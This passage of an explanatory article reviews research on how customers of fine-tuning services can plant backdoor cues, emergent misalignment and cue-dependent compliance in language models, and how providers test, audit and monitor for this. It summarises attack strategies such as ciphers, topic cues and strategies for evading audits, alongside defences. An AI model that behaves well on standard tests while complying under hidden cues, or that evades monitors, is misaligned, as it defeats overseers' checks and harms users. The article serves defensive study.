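| 20% | At most 0.4% | 22.3% | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | At most 0.4% | 25.0% | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |

The limits in the normal columns held for every mix up to 90% insecure code. Even when only a tenth of the data was harmless conversation, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. In the coding context, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers almost as often at 20% insecure code as at 90%, and models trained on a mix with only 5% still gave some. On certain questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, a pattern the averages hid. The researchers trained six models at three of the mixes to check this, and the pattern held.

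The harmless conversations contained ordinary helpful answers, so this isn't a test of injected refusals. It is still relevant to them because the two kinds of data came from such different sources that a model could hardly avoid learning to tell them apart, and injected safety data also usually comes from a single collection with its own wording and layout.

A second experiment removed that difference in format. In its training recipes, every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When fine-tuned on a set with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the normal questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to three of them, at rates of 8.7%, 4.3% and 1.4%. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, did not fall.

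These numbers are small compared with the coding results, but the cue was only a topic. Every example was a recipe in the same style, so matching the layout of the safety data to the customer's file would not have removed that cue.

The paper's main text reports zero misalignment on normal questions at every mix of recipes, but its appendix reports some for GPT-4.1. With only 10% poisonous recipes, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several normal questions, and this misalignment increased with the share of poisonous recipes. The other model showed no misalignment on normal questions after the same training on the same data.

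The second remedy was to train on good data after the bad. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the normal questions almost disappeared. In the coding context the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the normal rate. The remedy did not eliminate the problem, as the paper says, but 0.41% of at most 2,400 scored answers is only about ten answers. In earlier work by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding. The comparison is loose, but training on good data afterwards seems to have worked far better than mixing it in. GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment in the coding context, in DeepSeek's case even after about 43,000 conversations.

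The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour sound requested or expected, in the hope that the model won't carry it over to normal use. The researchers tried this on data that makes a model claim to be Adolf Hitler when the user asks for answers in a particular layout. Without inoculation, the models made the claim 31% of the time when given the layout. With it, most made the claim in 1% of answers or fewer when there was no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and some prompts that told the model to do the opposite also raised it substantially. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases had this effect. Even someone who knows the exact training data may not be able to predict which prompts will trigger the behaviour.

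Some of the cues were phrases that ordinary users might type. In a replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, the bad data was poor security advice, and the model gave misaligned answers when asked to explain something for a beginner. An honest customer whose data includes a small set of bad examples could end up with a model that misbehaves for a recognisable group of users while passing every standard test.

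Dubiński and colleagues explain their results in much the same terms as the table of losses. Training can reduce the loss by changing the model's behavior everywhere or in a specific context, and the remedies they tested reduce the general change without fully erasing the specific one. They call their experiments a toy setting. OpenAI gave them access to fine-tuning without its safety filters, so the results don't show that its commercial service would have accepted the data or released the models.

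They also cite a case closer to how companies train models, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training in a chat format to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models carried out longer tasks with tools. That safety training was far more extensive than a few hundred injected refusals, yet it still didn't fully carry over to a different format.

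### Whether a cue survives more safety training

A provider might train on refusals both during and after the customer's job. In theory, the later training should do little against a split policy. A model that already refuses plain requests has a q near zero on them, so training on more plain refusals barely changes the model.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that simple safety retraining could often remove the earlier backdoors that researchers implanted through fine-tuning. One explanation it reports is that, even with the cue present, activity in the model's middle layers still mostly reflected the harmful request, so training on refusals changed the same internal pathway that the cue relied on. This helpful leakage gives some hope that refusal training can carry over to contexts its examples don't include.

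Newer attacks aim to survive this step, though according to the survey, attackers have not yet worked out how to make them both durable and inconspicuous. But Souly and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues both cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained "sleeper agent" models whose cued behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, and was more likely to persist in larger models.

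Souly's group also continued training a model on clean data after teaching it to switch language on a cue. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had spaced the examples containing the cue. The experiment took place during pretraining and involved no refusals, so it is weak evidence of how many refusals a provider would need.

For a provider, retraining afterwards still looks like a better bet than mixing alone, despite the extra cost.

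### Tying refusals to a secret prompt

Providers can also use the mechanism behind these attacks. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, in which the provider plants its own cue. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens (words or fragments of words) and places it before the system prompt in each injected refusal, leaving the customer's examples unchanged. Once the model is live, the provider adds the same secret prompt to every request.

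During training, the model learns to refuse harmful requests when the secret prompt is present. The prompt is always present in use, so the model should always refuse them. The customer's harmful examples may even strengthen this effect, because they train the model to comply when the prompt is missing.

The researchers tested this with the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used and only 11 refusals, one for each category of harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so these rates aren't comparable with those from a GPT-4 judge.

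| Training data | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| 100 harmful examples and 11 plain refusals | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| 100 harmful examples and 11 refusals with the secret prompt | 3.64% | 14.91% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 75% lower with the secret prompt than with plain refusals, but still almost three times the original model's. On Llama, the secret prompt brought the rate nearly back to the original model's. It took 300 examples of plain refusals to get about the same result there, a rate of 4.73%. Scores from a GPT-4 judge showed the same improvement.

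Two further tests on Llama suggest that the protection comes from the learned association between the secret prompt and refusal. Adding the secret prompt at inference to a model trained on plain refusals hardly helped, leaving the attack success rate at 33.09%. When a model was trained with the secret prompt, omitting it at inference raised the rate from 3.64% to 26.18%. The protection therefore depends on the provider controlling every request, as it does in a hosted service.

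Every live request carries the secret prompt, so a model that refused every request carrying it would be useless. The defended models didn't do this, and their scores on general tests were close to those of the attacked models without the defence. Wang and colleagues argue that the original model already links harmful requests to refusals, so 11 examples can strengthen that link but are too few to create a new one between harmless requests and refusals.

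The method also worked when harmful examples made up a small part of a normal job. With 1,000 dialogues to summarise and 100 harmful examples, the rate was 72.00% without a defence, 22.55% with plain refusals and 10.55% with the secret prompt. Summary quality, measured by overlap with reference summaries, fell slightly from 0.48 to 0.46. For a job with no harmful examples, the method lowered the rate from 6.55% to 0.73%, below that of the original model.

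The choice of refusals mattered more than the headline result suggests. Eleven refusals picked at random from the same pool of requests left a rate of 7.64% on Llama, and eleven requests written by a language model left 20.73%. The best result came from refusals covering exactly the 11 categories in the test, though with different questions. A provider won't usually know the attacker's categories so precisely.

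### What the secret prompt assumes

The method assumes, first, that the customer doesn't know the secret prompt when preparing the file. A customer who knew it could include it in the harmful examples, and the prompt would then no longer distinguish the provider's safety data from the customer's data. Wang and colleagues use random tokens partly because users might guess a meaningful prompt and break its link with refusals.

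Random tokens are practically impossible to guess, but the prompt could still leak. The provider adds it to every request the customer sends to the finished model, and language models sometimes reveal text from their own prompts. A provider should probably assume a determined customer will eventually learn the prompt for a model they have already trained.

This matters only if the provider reuses the prompt. Generating a new random prompt for each job would take almost no effort and would make old ones useless. The method doesn't seem to need one particular string, since the researchers averaged their tests of prompt length over five random prompts for each length. If customers can fine-tune the same model again, the second job would also need a new prompt and new refusals.

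The second assumption, that the customer's data doesn't teach a competing cue, is harder to guarantee. The provider's cue and the customer's cue give four combinations.

| | Customer's cue absent | Customer's cue present |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret prompt absent (training only)** | The customer's ordinary examples | The customer's harmful examples, which teach compliance |
| **Secret prompt present (training and all live use)** | The injected refusals | No training examples |

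An attacker's live requests all fall in the lower right cell. The training data contains no examples with both cues, so the loss doesn't favour either answer. The model's answer depends on which association is stronger and on how the model combines them.

The paper's main experiments don't settle this, because the attacker in them never plants a cue. The closest test used data that gives the model an obedient identity through a distinctive system prompt. In that test, the secret prompt lowered the rate on Llama from 89.45% to 0.36%. In the main experiments, though, the injected refusals carried the same system prompt as the customer's harmful examples. The safety data therefore matched the most visible feature of the attack, and the secret prompt was the main difference between the two. Customers of a real service use many system prompts, and some may vary them within one file.

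Dubiński and colleagues found that combining cues can have unpredictable effects. Their Hitler models without inoculation had learned to respond to a requested layout and had seen no special system prompt in training. These models made the claim 31% of the time, but adding various system prompts moved the rate to anywhere from 0% to 69%. An unfamiliar secret prompt might therefore weaken or strengthen a customer's cue, even without any effect from refusals.

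The customer also has an advantage in the number of examples. If an association grows stronger with more examples, as Souly and colleagues found for cue-marked data, then 11 refusals could be competing with several hundred marked examples. The provider can add more refusals, but this strengthens the lower left cell and helps with the lower right only if refusing generalises across the cue.

The most direct fix would be to add the missing examples by rewriting some refusals in the customer's format and putting the secret prompt in front of them. This combines the method with format-matched safety data, which tends to miss rare formats. It could also miss a cue that consists of a topic, since that might not look like a format.

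## Testing whether the safety data has held

A provider that mixes refusals into customers' fine-tuning jobs needs to know whether the method works against hostile customers in general and whether each customer's model is safe to host. It can test the method in advance by running attacks itself, since it then knows their details. But when it checks a customer's model, it knows only what is in the training file.

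### Playing the hostile customer

For each planted attack, the provider needs the original model and three fine-tuned copies: one trained on the harmless part of the file, one on the whole hostile file, and one on the hostile file with refusals mixed in. Without the harmless copy, the provider can't tell the attack's effect from the weakening of safety behavior that any fine-tuning can cause.

All four models then answer the same harmful requests. They also answer harmless requests and questions from the customer's task, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. Plain requests are enough to test only one of the four strategies.

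| Strategy | What to vary | Harmful test requests |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful examples | Harmful share and size of the file | Plain, including some from outside the collection that supplied the refusals |
| Encoded or oddly formatted content | The encoding, with some encodings kept back while building the defence | Plain, and encoded as in the file |
| Harmless-looking data | Wording, layout and system prompt of the examples | Plain, and in the file's own layout and system prompt |
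| Refusing only in the format of the safety data | Number of cue-marked examples, and refusals per marked example | Without the cue, with it, and with similar cues |

The result also depends on which plain requests the provider uses. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on school maths lowered its harmful-response rate substantially on one public test and raised it on another. A provider that ran only one of these tests could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the model had become less safe.

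A trial at a single harmful share can also mislead. *Safety Anchor* (2026) gives harmful-response rates for Qwen2.5 7B under several defences.

| Defence | 5% harmful | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 68.7% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Lisa | 26.3% | 28.6% | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepAlign | 15.8% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 33.6% |
| SBR | 5.4% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 6.2% |

DeepAlign's rate more than doubles from the first column to the last, while SBR's hardly changes. The trial should also include low shares of harmful data, since Goel and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning left all five of their models unsafe even when only 1% to 9% of the data was harmful.

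The mixing rate needs its own sweep. *GR-SAP* (2026) tried rates from 0% to 30% and found 10% sufficient. In most cases safety got worse again towards 30%, and Llama 3's harmful score after maths training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Zhang and colleagues found that models became less safe as the mixing rate rose when the refusals came from one public collection. With refusals from another collection, a few helped a lot, but adding more sometimes raised the harmful-response rate. Safety gains also generally came with more refusals of harmless requests.

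None of this can safely be assumed to hold for a different base model. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on the same ordinary instructions caused no obvious drop in safety in Llama 3 but a severe drop in Qwen2.5.

Testing four strategies at four doses, with and without refusals, would take 96 jobs if each combination were run three times. Egler and colleagues paid OpenAI an average of $120 a job, and at that price the trial would cost about $11,500. A provider would pay its own computing costs instead of the retail price. That seems cheap for a safeguard that applies to every customer. Some of the work may already exist in reusable form, since *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) offers a suite for stress-testing models against fine-tuning and other tampering.

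### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. If its true harmful-response rate on requests of this kind is p, the chance of that happening is

(1 − p)^300

The 95% upper bound is 0.99%, the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For any clean test of n requests, the bound is approximately 3 / n.

| Requests, all answered safely | 95% upper bound on the rate |
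|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matters because the 330-request test has only thirty requests per category. A model that refused all thirty malware requests could still answer almost one in ten malware requests in general, and an attacker interested in malware won't care about the other categories. Even a 1% rate is not very reassuring against someone who can ask repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

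The calculation treats the 300 requests as random draws from everything a user of that kind might ask. In practice, someone chooses the requests in a test set, so the true uncertainty is larger. Asking thirty requests ten times each doesn't help much either, because the repeats give little information about how the model responds to other requests.

If the original model already gives some harmful answers, the provider has to test whether the fine-tuned model gives more. Because both models answered the same requests, the provider can compare them request by request, which is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose the original model gives six harmful answers to 330 requests and the fine-tuned model gives fourteen. If fine-tuning had no effect on safety, an answer that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. If eight answers changed from safe to harmful and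 none changed back, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. If twelve became harmful and four became safe, the totals are the same, but the probability of at least twelve of the sixteen changes being harmful is 3.8%, so the evidence that fine-tuning did harm is clearly weaker.

These figures describe one trained model. A claim about the method must account for variation between training runs, so its sample size is the number of runs. If a provider runs twenty test attacks of its own and all twenty resulting models pass, the upper bound on the share of such attacks that would get through is 14%, however many requests each model answered.

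### Why plain tests say nothing about an unknown cue

Let p be the harmful-response rate on plain requests and p_c the rate on requests that carry a cue only the attacker knows. The chance of a clean result on 300 plain requests is (1 − p)^300, which doesn't depend on p_c. For the same p, a clean result is therefore as likely from a model that always complies when it sees the cue as from a model with no cue, and testing 3,000 plain requests instead of 300 doesn't change this.

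The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* includes an experiment in which researchers trained a cue into two small models that had already had safety training, then trained each model further on 50 refusals.

| Model | Plain requests, before and after | With the cue, before | With the cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0%, 0% | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0%, 0% | 56% | 6% |

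The repair worked on Qwen and failed on Llama, and a provider testing plain requests would have measured 0% all four times.

Guessing is not a practical way to find the cue. If the cue were a single word from a vocabulary of 50,000, trying 300 words would give a 0.6% chance of finding it. If it were two words in a particular order, 300 guesses would give a chance of about one in eight million.

A cue learned from the customer's file has to be somewhere in that file, so the provider can take the surroundings of real customer examples (system prompt, layout, opening and closing phrases) and place known harmful requests in them. If 1% of the examples carry the cue, a random 300 examples will include at least one of them 95% of the time. If even one of the 300 answers is harmful, the provider needs to send more requests in the same surroundings, because a single harmful answer would be easy to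 overlook in an average of 0.3%. This test would probably miss a cue that is a topic, such as the seafood recipes that Dubiński and colleagues used, because replacing the customer's request also removes the topic.

Other researchers look for the cue inside the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reviews earlier attempts, whose results vary widely. One scanner identified 36 of 41 compromised models with no false positives, while a model trained to read weights recovered none of 100 cues, and a gradient-based method did about as well as sampling random sentences. The paper's own statistic requires only harmless fine-tuned copies of the same base model, not examples of the attack. A fine-tuning service already has many fine-tuned copies, but it must be able to trust that they are harmless.

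Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, test methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base. Their best method ranked a word naming the planted behaviour among its top ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. They defeated each family of methods, but another family still worked each time. Their countermeasures changed the training procedure or the weights, which customers of a fine-tuning service don't normally control, so the methods may hold up better on such a service than on open models.

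A third approach is to train the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a behaviour and tests how readily the behaviour appears. This distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from controls in cases where two prompting techniques could not. The auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, but answering harmful requests is an obvious one to test first.

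### Auditing agents

A post-training audit usually runs a fixed set of test requests and compares the result with a threshold, roughly as Microsoft describes for its own service. Egler and colleagues instead used an agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to check next. They gave it the customer's training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole file, query both models, run code, and run the 330-request test, either in its standard form or adapted to a pattern it had found in the file. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

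The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with no special training. The researchers ran it on thirteen models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks that basic content moderation could not detect, including two ciphers, a backdoor, an obedient identity, and a file with 1% adversarial examples. The other five came from harmless jobs chosen as difficult cases, including general instructions, protein data, the Kashmiri language, and code with security flaws for teaching purposes. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of hostile jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set.

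| What the agent could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the two models only | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| File and models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| File, models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits reviewed by another agent (file and models) | 49.4% | 50.7% |

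The standard test alone missed four out of five hostile audits. The adapted test, which needs the file, made the largest difference. Injected refusals might widen the gap between the two tests, but Egler and colleagues did not add them to any of the jobs.

The main result is 56.2% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, based on one false positive in 100 audits. In the row for all tools, the difference between 56.2% and 6.2% detection depends on that one harmless audit, which scored at least 9. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false positive would be compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five jobs, twenty times each. The researchers also set the threshold using the same audits they report, which tends to make the result look better. Having an eleventh agent review ten audits looks more reliable, since the detection rate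 then hardly depends on which threshold the provider picks.

Some of the false positives were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The agent made a clearer mistake with the protein job, which it gave high scores because it took the data for false medical information.

The average over eight attacks also overstates how well the auditing agent would do against a real attacker, who would choose the least detectable attack. Here that was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up bad behaviour from number sequences that another model produced. The agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with irrelevant training examples and failed, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed, or might write examples that persuade the agent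 the file is harmless.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing on 56 models with planted hidden behaviours. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, which are what customers of a fine-tuning service upload. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the auditing agent, so a provider should measure the whole audit rather than add up the scores of its parts.

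### Ten hostile jobs in ten thousand

Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten are hostile, and audits each one with the all-tools agent at its reported rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile jobs | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Honest jobs | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 105.5 | 9,894.5 | 10,000 |

About one flagged job in nineteen comes from an attacker. Automatically blocking every flagged job would turn away a hundred honest customers to stop five or six attackers, and would still miss four or five others. Reviewing the flagged jobs by hand is more sensible. At an hour each, the reviews would take about thirteen working days, which a company running 10,000 jobs can presumably spare.

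If the true false-positive rate is 4.7%, false alarms rise to about 470 and only about one flag in 85 is correct. The ten-audit version produced no false positives, but zero out of 100 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 300 honest jobs wrongly flagged.

An audit using only the file and the two models cost about $1 and took several minutes. At that rate, ten thousand audits would cost about $10,000, and running the ten-audit version ten thousand times would cost at least $100,000. The adapted test and the summary tool add to these costs.

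Detection rates also depend on what happens after a flag. If a customer can resubmit without consequences and has a 44% chance of passing each audit, at least one of three attempts would pass 82% of the time, assuming the audits are independent. Closing the account after a confirmed flag, or reviewing a customer's jobs together, makes a bigger difference than improving audit accuracy by a few points.

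Audits also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a dataset that had passed OpenAI's checks later failed with the same settings. A reply says OpenAI had issued a fix. One thread is weak evidence, but it's a reason to keep a set of reference jobs, some hostile and some harmless, and rerun them whenever the audit or the base model changes.

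### Defences against attacks from another stage

No single safeguard catches everything, so a provider will want to combine several. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested how well defences built for one stage of a model's life work against attacks from another. Its five joint experiments used open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

| Attack | Defence from another stage | Result |
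|---|---|---|
| Cue trained in during fine-tuning | Pruning suspect weights afterwards (Antidote) | Rate with the cue fell from 84% to 44% on one model; on another it rose from 64% to 98% |
| The same | Shifting the trained weights back towards a safe model's (Safe LoRA) | Fell on four of five models, but stayed at 62% and 70% on two of them |
| The same | Detecting requests that carry the cue (BEAT) | At most 2% detected at a 5% false-positive rate |
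| Malicious add-on weights merged into a model | Safe LoRA | Fell by at most 4 points, to between 87% and 93% |
| Cue planted in the layer that turns words into numbers | Three defences applied before fine-tuning | 24 of 27 success rates were 100%, the other three 98% |

The survey concludes that single-stage defences rarely generalise to attacks from other stages. The last two rows are weaker evidence of this for a fine-tuning service, because those attacks need access to the weights, which customers don't have. The attack in the last row also flips the labels of film reviews and doesn't involve refusals. One of the three defences that failed against it was the secret-prompt method of Wang and colleagues, so that failure is little evidence of how the method copes with harmful requests.

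In the first three rows, some of the models had never had safety training, so a repair method had nothing to restore. Qwen3 4B Instruct had received safety training, but its rate with the cue was only 4% to 8% before any defence. The most relevant case is Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where pruning lowered the rate from 84% to 44% and Safe LoRA lowered it from 80% to 70%. The detector caught 2% of the marked requests. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so one answer changes it by two percentage points.

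The detector's results show that a published score may not hold on other models. Its developers had reported an average AUROC of 99.6%, where 50% is chance, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It scored 74% on the small Llama and below 10% on two models without safety training, where it usually ranked harmless requests as more suspicious than marked ones.

None of the five experiments mixes safety data into the attacked job. It is still unknown whether injected refusals make a later repair easier or hide the damage that needs repair. A provider could answer this by adding an audit and a repair step to each job in the 96-job trial.

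### Four strategies and five safeguards

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that defences that judge training examples or live requests one at a time are limited, because an attack can consist entirely of examples and requests that are individually harmless. They got their attacks past OpenAI's service and a stronger monitor they built themselves, although the harmful answers they extracted were to multiple-choice questions.

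*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a monitor that is calibrated on normal traffic and then compares live requests with the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. It flagged 93% to 100% of uses of a planted cue the first time they occurred, with false positives below 1%, and needed no examples of the cue. The monitor would presumably need recalibrating for each customer's model. Reusing one fixed monitor across fine-tuned copies is riskier, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier work had not systematically tested whether such monitors stay reliable after routine changes to a model.

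In the table, "effective" means that the harmful-response rate stayed close to the original model's or that the safeguard caught roughly nine in ten attacks. "Untested" means that none of the works in the table tried the combination. Monitoring in use covers checks on live requests other than activation monitors. Most of the untested cells are in the columns for monitoring in use and activation monitors, because researchers built these monitors for ciphers and cues and did not try them on models whose refusals had worn away. Ordinary filters on readable requests should help in those cases, but that is a guess.

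| Strategy | Data screening | Injected safety data | Activation monitors | Audits | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More harmful examples** | Tested and effective up to a 50% harmful share (Ham and colleagues); tested and weak at 90%, where 25% of attacks still succeeded (*GradShield* (2026)) | Tested and weak when simply mixed in (Ham and colleagues); tested and effective with careful selection and limits on weight changes (Chen and colleagues) | Untested | Tested and effective, as plain test requests exposed the damage (Qi and colleagues) | Untested |
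| **Encoded or oddly formatted content** | Tested and weak (Halawi and colleagues; Davies and colleagues) | Tested and weak, with refusals that the attacker wrote (Halawi and colleagues) | Tested and effective, including on new ciphers (Youstra and colleagues) | Tested and weak (Egler and colleagues) | Tested and weak on the worst cipher (Youstra and colleagues) |
| **Harmless-looking data** | Tested and weak (Eiras and colleagues) | Tested and weak with standard refusals, tested and effective with format-matched ones (Eiras and colleagues) | Untested | Tested and weak (Egler and colleagues) | Untested |
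| **Refusing only in the format of the safety data** | Tested and weak (Egler and colleagues) | Tested and weak (Qi and colleagues) | Tested and effective (*Watch the Weights*) | Tested and weak with standard questions (Dubiński and colleagues); agents gave a cue visible in the file some of their highest risk scores (Egler and colleagues) | Tested and weak (*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*) |
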